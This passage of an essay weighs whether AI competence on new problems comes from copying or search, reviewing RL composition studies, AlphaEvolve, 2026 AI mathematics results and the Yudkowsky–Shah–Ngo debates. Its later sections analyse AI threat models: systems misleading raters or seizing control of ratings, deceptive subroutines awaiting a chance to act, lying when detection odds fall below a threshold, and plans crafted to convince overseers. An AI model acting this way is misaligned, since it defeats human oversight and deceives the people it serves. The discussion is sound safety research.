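*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict them. It used reinforcement learning to train models on two mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but mostly failed to combine them. The training probably explains the difference. Yuan and colleagues also found that a model trained only on single operations fails to combine them, but learns to do so once training includes some simple combinations.

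Later studies support this explanation. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of problems, where the second required the answer to the first, raised its accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. Kong and colleagues left one skill out of a model's reinforcement learning. They found that drilling the skill alone didn't restore the model's ability to combine it with others, but practising combinations that used it did. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that practising combinations also improves the separate skills, so there may be little reason to drill them alone.

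Some combinations are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 28, one solution is (7 − 3) × (5 + 2). After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and produced solutions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced structures like (7 − 3) × (5 + 2) first. They stayed weak on structures like 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)), perhaps because a model that writes from left to right has to write the 7 before working out the rest.

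*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled more tightly what the model had copied. Its puzzles used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 under made-up names. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of steps. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind, and working backwards by undoing the steps suits the second. One model learned only to work forwards, another learned only to work backwards, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random. All three got about 80% of short puzzles right.

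After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The third model reached at least 95%, mainly because it had learned which method suited which puzzle. None of the models invented a method it hadn't been shown. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, but *OMEGA* also found accuracy near zero on problems that needed a new strategy, and Sun and colleagues reported persistent weakness on such problems.

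These experiments are consistent with the idea that copying provides the parts, while search chooses well among them and teaches the model to combine them. At the scale of these studies, reinforcement learning can find solutions that a base model wouldn't produce in a few hundred tries, especially when partly correct answers earn some reward. But there is little evidence in these experiments of a model inventing a strategy that isn't closely related to any it copied. The largest AI companies train at a far larger scale and haven't published comparable tests, so their models may not have the same limits.

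### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs without changing the language model it uses (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It needs a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. The system keeps a database of the programs it has tried. It picks a few, mostly good ones but with some variety, and shows them with their scores to a Gemini model, which proposes changes to the code. The system runs and scores the changed program and, if it is promising, adds it to the database for later rounds to build on.

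This is Campbell's variation and selection, but the variants are much less blind than mutations because Gemini has learned from a great deal of human code what a sensible change looks like.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method uses 64, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. For complex numbers, nobody had improved on that in the 56 years before AlphaEvolve's result.

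To find the method with 48 multiplications, AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. It made 15 successive improvements to the program, which then found the method. AlphaEvolve was therefore searching for a better search program, using copied knowledge of how to write and tune programs of this kind.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues also tested a version without the evolutionary cycle, in which the language model kept trying to improve the same original program. It did worse on this kind of problem, so the gain came partly from building on earlier successes and not just from asking the model many times. It is still unclear how much any single improvement depended on something similar in Gemini's training data. People supplied the score, and they had to know how to recognise a better answer before AlphaEvolve could look for one.

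### The mathematics of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for one agent running nonstop.

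Such an effort probably involved trying many things, but we can't tell this from the totals alone. Ten thousand agents might pursue rival ideas and keep the best one, or they might divide one long proof into pieces. Only the first approach would be a search among strategies, though proving each piece could also take a lot of trial and error.

The origin of the strategy is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months couldn't have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea and the agents searched for a way to carry it out. If OpenAI is right, the agents either found the idea themselves or put it together from published mathematics.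 The proof's validity doesn't depend on which account is right, so checking it by computer can't settle the dispute.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof for the harder case with no outside force. Terence Tao describes it as heavily assisted by AI (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, November 2026), so here too it is hard to tell which ideas came from the people and which from the AI.

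In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the 722 came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

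The method looks very different from the one in September. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This might suggest that the model simply knew how to solve them, just as someone who knows long multiplication can multiply two large numbers.

A model that solves a problem from a single prompt may still have searched for the solution. Before it answers, it can write a long chain of reasoning in which it tries an approach, finds the flaw and starts again. This is search in the narrow sense, and the person who typed the prompt may not see any of it. The model's training may also have included reinforcement learning on many thousands of other problems, which is search in the broad sense. A single prompt does show that no person steered the work along the way.

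The published problems were also selected to some extent, since the model made progress on about 9% of those it received. This selection explains why the list looks impressive, but not how the model solved any particular problem. Random text wouldn't have solved any of the 4,000. Yue and colleagues' test, which compares a model with its own base over many tries, would be the most informative, but outsiders can't run it because OpenAI hasn't released the model.

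AI systems do much worse on less well-defined research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

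Reusing ideas is consistent with copying, and relying on first attempts means that the models did little searching. A plausible reason is that nobody can check a research report the way a computer checks a proof. Without a reliable score, good reports are harder to reward in training, and a model can't easily identify the better of two drafts. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Its tests don't prove this explanation, and the unreleased models might do better.

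### The forecasts of 2021

These results can be compared with two forecasts by Yudkowsky. In the November 2021 exchange with Shah, he doubted that large transformers trained on online text would learn to reason about engineering as well as a smart human before another kind of AI ended the world. He imagined people experimenting with descendants of GPT-4 but never getting them to design interesting new things by writing out their reasoning. Meanwhile "Living Zero", an imaginary successor to MuZero that learned throughout its life, would be getting better at designing complicated things. DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess and video games without being told the rules, by learning a world model and searching in it.

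The order of events in this forecast was wrong. The systems that now write large programs and prove important theorems descend from text predictors, and nothing like Living Zero overtook them. Language models also write out reasoning that leads to new results, though Yudkowsky imagined people failing to achieve this.

His doubt about training on text alone has held up better, because the leading models now also learn from their own scored attempts, as MuZero did. He had extended that doubt to models trained further on human ratings of their text, but those ratings are people's opinions of an answer, while proof checkers and program tests check whether it works. He also allowed that his predictions might not hold after "relatively small architectural changes". Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the training rather than the architecture, so this exception comes close to what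 happened but doesn't quite cover it.

Shah predicted that researchers would find a way to let models spend more computation on harder problems, which they had tried to do for years without much success. Models that write longer reasoning for harder problems do roughly this, so Shah's prediction was one of the better ones in the exchange.

The other forecast was about mathematics. Yudkowsky had allowed that a shallow system might use self-play and very deep search to prove a theorem just out of human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, but he wasn't sure this would work. Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than people.

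AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the possibility that Yudkowsky allowed for was real, and Ngo's higher expectation looks reasonable. They didn't get there the way Yudkowsky described, because these models learned a great deal of mathematics from human writing. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether they succeeded through shallow patterns and an enormous search or through a deeper understanding of mathematics. The first explanation seems to fit Navier–Stokes, given the 10,000 agents, but it is harder to apply to a model that received one prompt.

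## What does the source of a competence tell us about the system that has it?

A car's route planner searches by comparing many routes and picking the fastest, but nobody worries that it will resist when the driver enters another address. People who argue that competence at new problems has to come from search are usually working towards a further claim, that an AI able to do new and impressive things will pursue outcomes and get in the way of people who want different ones.

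Shah laid out the whole argument in his draft summary of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo. Developers select for systems that do impressive things, and this eventually produces systems with a general ability to reason about consequences, because no other kind of system keeps getting more impressive. The selection doesn't constrain the goals of that reasoning, and a system can achieve most goals more easily if it survives and gains power. In the log of his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky objected to the wording about constraining goals but accepted the conclusion that we should expect a catastrophe by default.

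### Origin, operation and ownership

This argument runs through three statements about a system:

- **Origin:** search produced its competence.
- **Operation:** it searches when it runs.
- **Ownership:** it has goals of its own, which it goes on pursuing when the task changes.

A description can be true of the process that produced a system without being true of how the system works. In a discussion with Alexander about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Yudkowsky said that the training process that created it was "sort of consequentialist". He thought GPT-2 itself very probably wasn't, because it doesn't search possible courses of events for one with an outcome it prefers. He compared it to a blender, which may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would change his mind about a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, got some apples and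 blended them, and did this in several houses.

The claim about operation can also be true when the claim about ownership is false, as with the route planner. AlphaGo searches hard for winning moves, but Yudkowsky called it "relatively narrowly consequentialist" and said it wouldn't try to improve itself, since all its searching is about Go.

The step from origin to operation therefore needs the premise that training can more easily build one searcher than store the results of many searches, which I will call the economy premise. The step from operation to ownership needs the premise that what a system searches for on one task remains its target on other tasks and in the world outside them, which I will call the carry-over premise.

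### Is a searcher the easiest thing to build?

Yudkowsky gave Ngo a reason to believe the economy premise. Some problems are hard because they contain a great many subproblems. Overlapping patterns of thought that work on all the subproblems are an easy way to solve them, so many training processes will find such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* makes a similar argument based on the length of solutions. For a maze of 100 squares, a list of the best first step from every square to every other square has 9,900 entries, and each new maze needs a new list. A short program that searches for a path works in every maze. If training favours simple solutions, it should favour the program. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought this argument was strong enough to "probably rule out" the main alternative, a set of separate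 habits that each apply in some situations.

Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) replies that this is the wrong kind of simplicity. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, however long it takes to run. One of the shortest ways to sort numbers is to shuffle them until they happen to be in order, which takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different numbers. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov suspects this preference makes search look more natural to them than it is.

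Gradient descent instead works within a fixed limit on computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network that can take at most 50 steps in a row, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, or 5 billion in total. Suppose it has to play chess. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means judging 810,000 positions. If judging a position even roughly takes 10,000 operations, the search needs 8.1 billion, which is over the limit. A network that uses all its computation to judge the current position well may play better, and gradient descent doesn't favor the search just because it has a shorter description.

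Vendrov allows some exceptions. Random mazes have few regularities to exploit, so search takes little computation compared with the alternatives, and training could favor it for its simplicity. Evolution, the usual example of a search that produced searchers, had to fit its instructions for wiring a brain into 7.5 megabytes, by Yudkowsky's estimate. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 47,000 times as much space at two bytes each, so its training involved far less pressure to compress.

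The post's argument is also limited to search in the narrow sense. Gradient descent might still build a controller like the thermostat. Vendrov guesses that search is more brittle than control and more likely to fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations, but adds that either could be lethal in a capable enough system.

Much of the discussion under the post was about the word "search". Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan, and calls listing and scoring candidates "brute force". He pointed out that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agreed but called their reasoning "not very search-like", since they may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly. He also objected that "search" was a strange name for methods like the elimination that gave the customer the price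 of bread.

Another commenter made a better objection. They argued that a bundle of habits can't produce steam engines unless a long evolutionary process first bred those habits, yet people built them without generations of breeding better engineers. Vendrov credited culture, which lets people accumulate knowledge across space and time. The commenter replied that culture matters but so does search, and I agree, because somebody had to add each piece of knowledge that culture passed on. This makes the economy premise more plausible for new problems than for familiar ones, since stored answers can replace a searcher only where they apply. But the example supports only general problem solving in Wentworth's sense, which may involve few comparisons.

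Vendrov's budget also covers only a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning gets a new budget with every token, and the reasoning can itself be a search. So the operation claim is true of many current models, whether or not anything inside a single pass searches. The search is also easier to observe than Vendrov's readers had reason to expect, because some of it is written out.

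### Does the target carry over?

Players of *Super Mario Bros.* stamp on Goombas, small walking mushrooms, because they block the way to the end of the level. Yudkowsky told Shah that a scaled-up MuZero would try to remove humans for the same reason. It would need to learn only what counts as a Goomba in its current environment, without learning hostility. Shah agreed, assuming the system was pursuing a misaligned goal, and asked what that goal would be and how training would have produced it.

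Yudkowsky wrote a fuller answer for the end of the log. He argued that training a system hard on one exact objective produces a system that pursues things that happened to go along with the objective in training, rather than the objective itself. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they ended up building Moon rockets without much thought for how many descendants this would bring. Their abilities still worked far outside the environment they evolved in, but their aims no longer matched evolution's objective.

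He also argued that a perfect match could be fatal. If people rate a system's actions and the system learns exactly what produces high ratings, it will learn that misleading the raters can work, because people make systematic mistakes, and that seizing control of the ratings is more direct. No experiment would correct the system, because it would be right about what it had learned to maximize.

These are good reasons to expect that a system with goals would have the wrong ones, but weaker reasons to expect a system to have goals at all, because Yudkowsky starts from a system that already pursues objectives and asks which ones it pursues. The human example shows that a training process can produce something with lasting goals. But evolution rewarded humans for surviving and reproducing over whole lifetimes, which is much more like pursuing lasting goals than answering separate questions is.

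New problems make the carry-over premise harder to check. Yudkowsky told Alexander that a system trained to play Minecraft could turn out well if its makers could specify everything they wanted and it only ever faced the conditions it had trained in. Training would then remove any tendency that interfered with the score. A system used on unsolved problems is likely to meet conditions its training didn't cover, so its makers can't assume that training has corrected whatever it aims at there.

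### Is the plan dangerous whatever made it?

Yudkowsky's argument bypasses the question of ownership. When Shah summarised Ngo's hope for a limited AI that does alignment research, Yudkowsky replied that such systems are dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", not because of how they do it. He thought that leaving humans to carry out the plans wouldn't help much, because a plan powerful enough to save the world has enormous consequences whoever carries it out. He compared an AI whose plans were too weak to save the world to a rock.

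*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue that the blogger Raemon reconstructed from a conversation with Wentworth, describes a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth says that most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of doing so are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to be quite specific to respect them. If that took 30 extra bits, only about one working plan in a billion would qualify. The argument is about the list of plans, so it doesn't depend on an agent that wants anything.

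Shah tested the idea by asking whether Soares or Yudkowsky, if made much smarter, could write a plan to help an alien civilization that left the aliens able to correct it. Soares said he would be capable of it but not motivated. Yudkowsky gave much the same answer about the Babyeaters, aliens from his fiction who eat their young. Shah concluded the danger requires a planner with bad motives. Soares didn't dispute that a powerful system that only produced correctable plans for a given goal would solve most of the problem. He thought the hard part was pointing a powerful system at any chosen target.

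Shah then realised that he had misread Yudkowsky's remark that the plan itself is dangerous. He had taken it to mean that any plan for building tiny machines is dangerous, even one from a well-motivated source. He now understood Yudkowsky to mean that reading the plan first wouldn't make people safer, because a superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced them and still served its own ends. On that reading, the reply does address the question of ownership, because the danger comes from the planner's aims.

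The list of cancer plans has a similar gap. It gives the odds for someone who picks working plans at random, and no trained system does that. A system that learned from medical research will mostly suggest drugs and trials, because researchers do. The source of a competence does matter here, because Wentworth's argument is more worrying for a system that learned only from whether its plans worked.

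Ngo raised a different objection in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. So the structure alone can't settle whether the argument holds for curing cancer. One commenter suggested that it depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level.

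### Do copied skills bring human aims with them?

A model that learns medicine from what doctors write learns which drug to give, and also that doctors ask before they operate. tailcalled argued that competence copied from people brings some of their aims with it. Soares had argued that training constantly rewards patterns of thought that lead to success in many domains, while the particular values people care about aren't implicit in the problems an AI solves. Shah's reply to him was similar to tailcalled's point: a lot of human values are implicit in predicting text from the internet. Both Soares and Shah can be right, because Soares's point applies to a system that learns from results and Shah's to one that learns from people.

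A model can know about an aim without having it. The internet also contains the writing of swindlers, and a model that predicts all of it has to represent their aims as well as the doctors'. Which of these aims guide its actions depends on the situation and on its later training. Shah thought a model that already understood people's concepts might need only a little feedback to connect the right ones to its behaviour.

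Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the stronger claim that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they argue, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and a sufficiently advanced imitator should be a good one. They then reply to six opposing arguments, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour for ends of its own.

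The Rational Subroutine Argument, which has been attributed to Yudkowsky, has two steps. First, an imitator that can simulate people working out how to achieve their ends must contain a subroutine that can do that kind of reasoning. Second, this subroutine will probably discover that the best way to achieve its own ends is to gain control over humans, so it will gain that control.

Cohen and Hutter answer that people do "reasoning about means and ends" fairly well and a bit lazily, while an ideal planner would use every resource it could reach. Predicting people requires only the human kind of reasoning.

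Their other answer is that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose its goal is to manufacture computers, and its available actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. It returns a list of keystrokes, which is stored in the computer's memory, and no computers get made unless something carries them out. The subroutine could affect the world directly if its available actions were writing values into that memory. But the imitator contains the subroutine only because it helps to predict people, and people don't plan by choosing values in a computer's memory.

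This is a good answer to the argument as they state it, which infers ownership from operation without a carry-over premise. They also consider a subroutine that imitates people faithfully during training while waiting for a chance to act on its own goals. They reply that its only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation, and "A rock could do that", so gradient descent would tend to put its weights to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

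A more serious objection is that developers may not build imitators this faithful. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, agrees that a real simulation of a person, down to the algorithm, would have that person's goals. But he says that developers aren't trying to make simulations that stay faithful in very unfamiliar conditions, and won't, because the systems would lose too much competence. This matters most for new problems, because the training data cover only situations people have been in, and many different systems could match those data and still behave differently in other situations. Cohen and Hutter can reply that a sufficiently advanced imitator would predict what people would do there too, but it would still solve new problems only about as well as people do. Developers who want more have to move away from pure imitation, and the safety argument gets weaker as they do.

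### Competence that comes from results

Byrnes accepts much of this about imitators. He doesn't expect them to be ruthless by default, because the people they imitate mostly aren't. But he thinks a sufficiently capable system that gets its competence from outcomes, through reinforcement learning or planning, would by default lie and betray people whenever that served its goals, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. He also thinks only such systems can keep producing new science for long without human help, so he expects developers to turn to them.

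His reason is that such methods search for whatever raises the score. If a system scores well when the user is happy, drugging the user is an available strategy. If it loses points when someone catches it lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Suppose an undetected lie gains one point and a detected lie loses ten. Lying then raises the expected score whenever the chance of detection is below one in eleven, or about 9%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it.

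Alexander raised the same problem in children with Yudkowsky. A child punished for stealing could learn either not to steal or not to get caught. Most children seem to learn at least some real aversion to stealing, and Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't. Yudkowsky compared this to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. The animal already has the instructions for growing the fur and a sensor that switches them on. Without them, the cold wouldn't make its fur thicker. In his view, punishment helps to make children honest because evolution built in much of what honesty needs, and gradient descent won't reproduce that.

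AlphaGo is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's argument, since it learned largely from winning and losing but doesn't try to win by other means, such as bribing a referee. Byrnes replies that such systems can't think about bribery at all, whereas one that runs companies for years would have to understand people. He also grants that evolution produced people who are both capable and mostly kind, and he works on how developers could do the same with AI. His conclusion is therefore about what happens if developers don't solve that problem, and it leaves open how hard the problem is.

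It is also unclear how his distinction applies to models that learn from both sources. Gillen argues that if a system is highly capable, we already know it must contain some goal-directedness, so the share of reinforcement learning in its training tells us little more. He used to believe that models become more dangerous as that share grows, but now calls this a mistake. Gillen's argument relies on something like the economy premise and sets aside what Shah and tailcalled say about copied aims. Researchers could test it by training two models to solve the same hard problems equally well, one mostly on human reasoning and the other mostly on scores, and then giving both the same opportunities to cheat. Gillen's view suggests that the two would cheat about equally, whereas Byrnes's suggests that the one trained mostly on scores would cheat more.
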